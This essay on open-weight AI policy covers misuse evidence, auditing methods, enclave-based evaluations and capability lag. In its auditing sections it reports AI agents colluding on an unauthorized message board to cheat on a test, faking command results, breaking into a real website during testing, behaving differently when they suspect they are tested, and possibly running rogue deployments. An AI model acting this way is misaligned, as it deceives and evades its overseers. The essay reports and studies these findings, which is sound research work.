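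Open weights matter more to defenders who can't get access to closed models or whose work triggers the models' safeguards. *when guardrails go wrong* presents Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July as a clear example of open models making defense easier. The security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work at close to the standard of the best closed models. These cases show a benefit, but they are too few to compare with the attacks the NCSC has seen.

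Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers overall, despite calling GLM-5.2 an emergency. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), he points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organization, so they have less to gain from AI. He therefore wants companies with closed models to offer their best hacking models widely, with monitoring, and American companies to publish more weights.

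Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to protect everything. Zhang adds that defenders can't fully trust AI tools in important systems because the tools are still unreliable. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward thinking AI would favor attackers in the short term. The point about unreliability is awkward for reliability critics who support open weights, since unreliable tools hold back defenders more than attackers.

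Defensive work can also cause damage. By late November, US policymakers were looking into outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the dry brush. If he is right, open-weight models could eventually make software safer but leave many organizations worse off in the meantime. Organizations that can't afford to replace old systems would probably suffer most.

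### Sexual images made without consent

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2023 that people were already using open models to make such images. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that such abuse is well documented, but that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe it is. The available counts come from different groups and measure different things.

The clearest evidence against open weights is a 2025 count by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who found nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since late 2022. The targets ranged from celebrities to ordinary Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. About 96% of the versions depicted women, and many had descriptions showing that their makers intended them for sexual images.

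These adapted models could hardly exist in such numbers without public weights, because their makers had to fine-tune an existing image model and share the result. CivitAI, which hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the adapted models harder to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

A closed service has also caused harm on a large scale, and much faster. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress and sexualize others in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as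 well as nudity, and did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. The number of abusive images was probably lower, but even a tenth of the estimate would be 300,000.

Users could do this by typing a request, without access to Grok's weights. The results appeared on a major social network, where the victims and their acquaintances could see them. Keeping a model's weights private protects people only if the company stops its customers from abusing the model. xAI restricted the feature for all users in January after regulators in several countries objected.

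The 3 million images and the 35,000 models don't show that the closed service did more harm, because a single downloaded model can produce any number of images on a private computer, and nobody will count them unless someone posts them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. That total covers videos made with any kind of AI, so it doesn't show how much of the growth open weights caused.

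Open weights have still clearly added something, because Grok's users could do this damage only for as long as xAI allowed it.

### Why the two sides read the gaps differently

The case that open weights have added harm is strongest for sexual images, weaker for hacking and weakest for biology. The harmful tools for sexual images are altered open-weight models. A government agency has seen hackers use open models, but nobody knows how many of those attacks would have happened without them. The evidence on biology concerns what language models might help people do, and most of it comes from studies that weren't designed to isolate the effect of public weights.

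This order is almost the reverse of a ranking by how much damage people fear from a single event. The July 2026 dispute was about the largest language models, but the image models that people adapt for abuse are much smaller, and a rule limited to the most capable models would probably miss them. So someone who wants to restrict Kimi K3 can't use the strong evidence about sexual images to make up for gaps in the evidence about viruses.

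Reliability critics tend to see the absence of a catastrophe as a failed prediction. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert quotes this as an example of exaggerated language, since people could download a similarly capable model in August and society kept working. Lambert also quotes a more careful forecast of "chaos" by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and says that so far the chaos has mostly affected people who run large digital products. Catastrophic-risk advocates can answer that a few quiet months are weak evidence when the event they fear is rare.

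Each response is reasonable for a different kind of danger. Suppose someone gives even odds to a warning that a new open-weight model will cause a hacking crisis. If the warning is right, there is an 80% chance of a visible crisis within two months. If it is wrong, the chance is 5%. After two months without a crisis, the probability that the warning was right is:

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

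If the warning is instead that open weights will cause one extra pandemic every 300 years, roughly what Greenblatt's estimate implies, a year without that pandemic lowers the probability that the warning is right from 50% to only 49.9%. Someone who started out undecided about both warnings should now mostly reject the one about hacking but remain almost undecided about the one about pandemics.

People also judge warnings about one risk by how warnings about another turned out. A critic who has seen several frightening forecasts about hacking fail may trust forecasts about biology less. That is fair if both sets of forecasts rely on the same kind of reasoning, but less so if the biology forecast comes from a virologist who never predicted anything about hacking.

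More testing before release may not lead the two sides to agree, because failing to find a danger is weak evidence that none exists. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

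A better-designed experiment could still narrow the disagreement about biology. Researchers could give one group an open-weight model without refusals, a second group a similarly capable closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third only the internet. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the open-weight model added to what people could already get from a closed one. Trials so far have mostly compared language models with the internet, but the comparison between open and closed models matters most for a decision about release.

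## Whether auditors can do their work without public weights

A company could keep its weights private and still let independent auditors examine its model. This arrangement, called structured access, gives chosen researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, with conditions meant to prevent leaks. In principle, it would give reliability critics the outside checks they want while keeping the weights of dangerous models from the public. Greenblatt expected better structured access to remove much of the advantage that open weights offer for research.

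*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only prompt a model and read its answers will miss serious problems. In 2021, when Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The paper calls that claim unsubstantiated.

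*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, and the results show how the system behaves. The two papers are compatible, since the second also discusses when auditors need more access.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor with an ordinary account can measure how often a model answers medical questions correctly, whether it treats similar job applicants differently, and whether known jailbreaks work. These tests can find a failure much more easily than they can rule one out. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in response to one in 10,000 typical requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the problem at all. If the failure appears only after an unusual phrase that someone planted in training, the chance is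 close to zero.

The next step is to let auditors use the model with its safeguards off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as black-box access because the auditor sees only text. The company disables its filters and may supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. Auditors can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They can also tell whether the model or a filter withheld an answer, which matters for reliability too. Some companies also show auditors the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This can reveal that a model did badly on a test deliberately rather than because the task was too hard.

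Tests like these can themselves cause harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had turned off the hacking filters and given the models internet access, and it found 19 cases of models going beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models. In the other incident, Irregular meant to keep its test offline but configured it wrongly. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests to lower safeguards.

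Some auditors also get the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next fragment of text. An auditor can use them to work out how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer:

chance of the answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one fragment, given the fragments before it. If an answer has three fragments with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the model will give it once in 10,000 tries on average. An auditor without the probabilities would need thousands of tries to find it. The calculation covers only that exact wording, however. Auditors can also use the probabilities to check a model's confidence, as in the hospital example. Companies have some reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can infer design details from them, such as the model's size.

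Fine-tuning lets auditors look for abilities that safety training has hidden. An auditor who can fine-tune a model will learn much more about what would happen if its weights leaked or the company sold fine-tuning to customers.

With full white-box access, auditors can read and change the model's internal activity. They can also calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, which lets them search for failures systematically. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models. Auditors of closed models have therefore relied on public weights for some of their best tools.

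Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions has to look for suspicious answers, while one with white-box access could train a simple program to guess, from the model's internal activity, whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program couldn't tell, that would be better evidence than the answers alone that the model doesn't adjust them to the user's politics. A better program might still be able to tell, and they acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

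White-box access has become more important because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed speculation about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary user can't edit a closed model's reasoning this way.

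Even the chain of thought may not reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview, the model wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but its internal activity suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from deeper access, but its argument is hard to dismiss when the companies' own staff examine models' internal activity.

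Auditors may also need to read documents and interview staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Training data can show whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. Internal records can show whether the company found a problem and released the model anyway, and staff can explain who responds when a monitoring system raises an alarm. Someone who downloads weights gets none of this, so a good audit of a closed model can reveal things that publishing its weights would not.

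### What auditors actually received

Most auditors in 2025 and early 2026 got brief black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers decided what access to give, and that access to models' internals, training data and internal test results was "highly limited". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week.

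*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled by miclchen, gives similar figures for other companies' models. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and the nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed at least nine groups that had tested one developer's models, none of which had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. In so little time, auditors can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or investigate a strange result.

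Some testers had more access than an ordinary account gives. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gave biology and hacking testers versions with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the chain of thought. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests rather than repeat them, because few organizations outside the big AI companies had the equipment to do so. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted. Auditors may therefore lack the hardware to test a model thoroughly even when its weights are about to become public.

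Several investigations in 2026 examined the companies much more deeply. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. Nobody could have reached this conclusion from the weights alone, because it depends on how each company supervises its agents.

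In July and August, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and to the monitor's instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found new vulnerabilities and described their work in a 61-page report for OpenAI.

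*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the chains of thought. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on a test. More than 7% of the records contained command results that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the team saw were trial runs that were easy to spot. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account for most of this.

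### Testing a model the auditor never holds

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without letting them take the weights away. In one, a company runs the auditor's analysis on its own servers and sends back only the results. The company must be careful about what it sends, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The auditor can develop the analysis on a mock version of the model first. Another option is to bring auditors into a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts can also penalize leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

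RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts to match kinds of access with the risks they create.

These arrangements protect the company's secrets but not necessarily the auditor's. If the company can see the test questions, it can train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. An auditor can avoid this with an open-weight model by downloading it and testing it privately. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to offer the same protection for a closed model, using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips keep its contents secret even from its owner. The process works roughly like this:

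1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip, which uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. One party rents the enclave. It calculates a fingerprint of all the software it is running, signs the fingerprint and sends it to both sides.
3. The company and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches software they trust.
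4. The company sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts everything in the computer's memory.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed on, and shuts down.

A company may not want to show the auditor all of its code because it can contain trade secrets. The enclave can then restrict the hidden parts to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out.

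In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind staff announced the first use of this method on a leading company's closed model. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester saw the weights and that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. An earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute used a public model as a stand-in, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

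The pilot succeeded as a demonstration, but Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the public learned nothing about how safe the Gemini model is. The model was also small and ran on one chip, whereas the largest models would need many enclaves working together. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing.

The testers also had to trust Google more than the ideal version of the method would require, which AVERI knew and accepted. An enclave protects its contents only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break in. Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's signed report. Some of its code also stayed outside the list of approved operations, because rewriting it would have been too much work.

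The pilot covered only questions and answers. In principle, an enclave could also run an auditor's analysis of the model's internal activity and release a summary, if both sides agreed on what the summary could reveal. The enclave would still prove only which software ran inside it, so the auditor would need other evidence that customers were using the same model.

### Who controls the audit

Critics of structured access object that the company chooses the auditor, sets the terms and can end the arrangement. Contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 give this complaint some support. Testers had to sign nondisclosure agreements and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under the contracts, OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and even the work testers produced. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that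 payment never depends on the result. But the published excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval, so a tester who found something embarrassing would have to rely on the company's good faith.

METR got better terms for its 2026 report. The four companies had no right to approve the report, though they could redact their own unpublished information. Any company could also withdraw without explanation before approving the use of that information, so readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR also admitted that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it didn't contest every redaction.

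The Hugging Face investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed to cover the agents' behavior in the attack, and almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and its systems remained compromised after July 13. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation worked. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

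There were so many records that the investigators also needed AI to read them. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. However, OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigators took no payment, and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

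Public weights avoid most of these problems. Anthropic didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.3 or publish a damaging report about it.

### What the law protects and requires

Many companies' terms of service forbid requests that look like misuse, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks without an invitation may lose an account or fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Kapoor, proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting flaws.

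US law only partly protects auditors. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it fits research on security flaws better than research on topics such as political bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. Full legal protection would make black-box testing safer for researchers, but it wouldn't give them deeper access to the models.

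A public body could also choose the auditors. In American financial auditing, a public company hires its own auditor, but the auditor must register with a public oversight board, follow common standards and avoid certain conflicts of interest. The company's choice of auditor matters less when someone else can punish the auditor for bad work.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. This right of access belongs to the Commission, so a university researcher who suspects a problem can't use it.

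Other rules leave more to the companies. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues tried to define it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers approved by a national regulator a right to obtain data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. A similar law for AI could let a regulator approve the researcher and the question, while the company kept its weights on its own servers. The company could object that a request was unsafe, but it couldn't refuse researchers just because they had criticized it. Researchers would depend on the regulator, which might be slow or reluctant to embarrass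 an important national company.

### Which purposes of openness an audit can serve

Audits are best at checking companies' claims. An auditor with white-box access, enough time and freedom to publish could test most of what a researcher could test with public weights, and could also examine the training data and the company's decisions. Few audits so far have met all those conditions. Even a good audit covers only the questions someone thought to ask, and a handful of auditors may share the same blind spots. Public weights let a skeptic repeat the test and catch the auditor's mistakes.

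Structured access does less to widen participation in research. A company could open a research service to thousands of people, but each would need vetting, and staff would have to review requests that might leak something. Well-known organizations such as METR will tend to get access before a student with an unusual idea. Legal protection would help the student more, because anyone can open an ordinary account. Researchers who want to build new models from an existing one would still need its weights.

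Auditors can't guarantee that their results will stay reproducible, because the company can retire the model. The investigators at OpenAI already faced this problem with the internal model they most needed to query. A law could require companies to deposit old weights in a secure archive, where approved researchers could run new tests years later. This would solve much of the problem of retired models that Dong and colleagues documented, though researchers would still depend on the archive's rules and funding.

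Audits do very little to spread power. They may expose a company that treats its customers unfairly, and a regulator may then act, but the customers still can't move, adapt or keep the model without the company's permission. Mandatory audits could help the largest companies if smaller competitors couldn't afford them, though a public fund could cover the smaller companies' costs. A reliability critic who mainly distrusts companies' claims could reasonably accept private weights in exchange for strong audit rights, but one who wants to stop depending on those companies could not.

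## What release restrictions can achieve when open models are months behind

If a company keeps a dangerous model's weights private and another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model five months later, the restriction has delayed public access to those capabilities by about five months. The value of restricting a release therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones (the capability lag) and on what people do with that time.

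### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

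The two ends of the range come from different tests. In one, models attempted 70 short hacking tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such networks and no staff were defending them.

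CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, but matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model's lead of d points on the resulting scale means:

odds of solving a task = 10^(d/400) × the other model's odds

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier across five subjects.

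Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would make the lag six months.

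Epoch estimates a longer lag for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. That put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag from different dates. AISI counted back from each open-weight model's release, while Epoch counted back from October for its hacking estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would put it about five months behind GPT-5.4. The lag grows every day between open releases and drops when a better open model appears.

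The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they can see. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a public software test, but they scored 42% and 78% on CAISI's own unpublished one. The gap on the public test may be smaller partly because strong models now score too close to the top. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

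A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index to put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the model it matched. Both were well behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries.

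The open-weight models cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford more attempts.

Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the best closed models may be further ahead of open ones than any public comparison shows. Epoch gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low.

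In July, AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Moonshot has now matched it. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June, though neither finished the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights. This may have weakened the model, but it evidently left a great deal of hacking skill.

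A reasonable estimate of open models' lag in hacking in 2026 is therefore four to seven months, though the lag is likely longer on unfamiliar tasks. AISI tested only hacking and says its results can't be applied to other abilities, including biology.

### Two conclusions from the same months

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the short lag to argue against relying on nonproliferation, which means reducing risk by limiting who can get dangerous capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar physical bottleneck for AI, because the methods are well known and rivals can catch up within months.

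Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that insisted on nonproliferation to need more and more power. Controlling a few American companies would achieve little while anyone could download a nearly equal model, so the government would also have to restrict open weights, license new models and perhaps limit paid access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They call the strategy brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had neglected its other defenses would suffer more.

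They want governments to put resilience first. For hacking, this would mean paying for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewarding experts who report flaws. For biology, it would mean screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous supplies. Such measures work whichever model an attacker uses. They cite the precedent of older automated tools for finding software flaws, which defenders made part of their routine work.

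Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, as when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet. The two also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies and businesses to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is the weakest part of their case, because a better policy doesn't help a hospital if nobody pays for its security test, and the open-weight model still arrives a few months later.

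Advocates of limits see those months as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues argue that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start before criminals had anything similar. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is a good reason for a delay, but it also suggests that some hospitals won't be ready when the delay ends. Britain's NCSC found that attackers this autumn were using known weaknesses, so many victims had already had time to protect themselves but hadn't done so.

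Kapoor and Narayanan write that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates are closer on a short delay before release than on trying to keep a capability scarce for years.

Amodei's argument about biology depends on restrictions that last for years. If a vaccine takes five years to develop and distribute, a six-month delay covers only a small part of that time. Anyone who relies on the argument has to explain how governments would keep comparable weights private for years, or rely on technical safeguards that remove the dangerous knowledge from the models.

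### When six months is worth a lot

Suppose a new closed model can exploit a flaw in the computers of 1,000 hospitals. Once criminals have an equally good open-weight model, each unrepaired hospital loses an average of $20,000 a month. Hospitals can repair 100 systems a month, and legitimate users would gain $10 million a month from having the weights. These numbers are invented.

If the developer releases the weights at once and repairs begin the same day, 1,000 hospitals are exposed in the first month, 900 in the second, and so on down to 100 in the tenth. That adds up to 5,500 hospital-months of exposure, or $110 million in losses. If the developer waits six months while hospitals make repairs, only 400 are exposed at release, and the total falls to 1,000 hospital-months, or $20 million.

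| Situation | Losses from attacks | Losses prevented | Benefits given up | Net value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $110 million | None | None | None |
| Six months, and hospitals use the time | $20 million | $90 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Six months, but hospitals wait for the first attacks | $110 million | None | $60 million | −$60 million |
| Six months planned, but a rival publishes an equal model after two | $72 million | $38 million | $20 million | $18 million |
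| Two weeks, and hospitals use the time | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The same six-month delay can be well worth having or a pure loss, depending on whether hospitals use it to make repairs. They can repair a flaw only if someone tells them about it, so a delay should work best when defenders have access to the closed model. Resilience and delay support each other here, because money for repairs makes each month of delay more valuable.

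Repairs can also create a new danger. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* that GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before the fixes reached users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, and the model succeeded for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who repair software before such a model is public avoid much of this risk. Once the model is public, they need to get fixes to users much faster.

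The calculation is different for a rare disaster. Suppose open weights would cause expected losses of $1 billion a year from engineered pandemics until a defense is ready in five years. A six-month delay would prevent $500 million of the $5 billion total. If the delay cost $60 million in lost benefits, it would be worthwhile even though nine tenths of the expected losses remained. If the expected loss were only $100 million a year, the delay would prevent $50 million, less than its cost. Nobody can measure the yearly figure well enough to tell these cases apart.

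### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026. Axios reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks.

During the two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, and only in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of volunteers who maintain open-source software. It acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

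The delay did little for the safeguards, which Anthropic's testers later bypassed with simple techniques, but it may have done more to get software flaws fixed. Z.ai's list of flaws included some in the Linux kernel, which runs on a large share of the world's servers. Two weeks can be enough to write and publish a fix, but is seldom enough for every organization to install it. Z.ai's count of the flaws it found doesn't show how many users had installed the fixes when the weights came out.

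*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models best at hacking. Those companies can keep the requirement for as long as they like, whereas Z.ai's partners and anyone relying on them for protection lost their advantage after two weeks.

A pause this short may cost a developer very little. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before posting the weights, and waited about two weeks with K3.1 Pro. It was the only seller of each model during those periods. A six-month wait would be much more expensive, because leading models quickly lose customers to newer ones. Developers might agree to two weeks without a law, but probably not to six months.

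### The rules on offer

Governments and companies have proposed or adopted several ways to handle open-weight releases.

| Approach | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Does it reach foreign developers? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor but don't restrict | Evidence of growing risk | Nobody, until the government decides to act | Officials can test any published model | US advice from 2024, since overtaken, though government testing continues |
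| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties for the largest | European Commission | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | In force, with a partial exemption for open-source releases |
| Test open and closed models alike | Dangerous capabilities | A public agency or supervised standards body | Only through control of the market or an international agreement | Voluntary in the US |
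| Tiered release | The developer's own judgment | The developer | Only if they choose it | Voluntary |
| Limits on Chinese models | The developer's nationality or conduct | Mainly the US Commerce Department | Yes, but copies remain | No general US ban |

The advice to monitor came in July 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The agency recommended against restricting open weights at that time, but wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and an administration plan that July encouraged open-weight models. CAISI still does much of the monitoring, but the government has no official rule for which test result would lead to a restriction. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published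 it, too late to affect that release.

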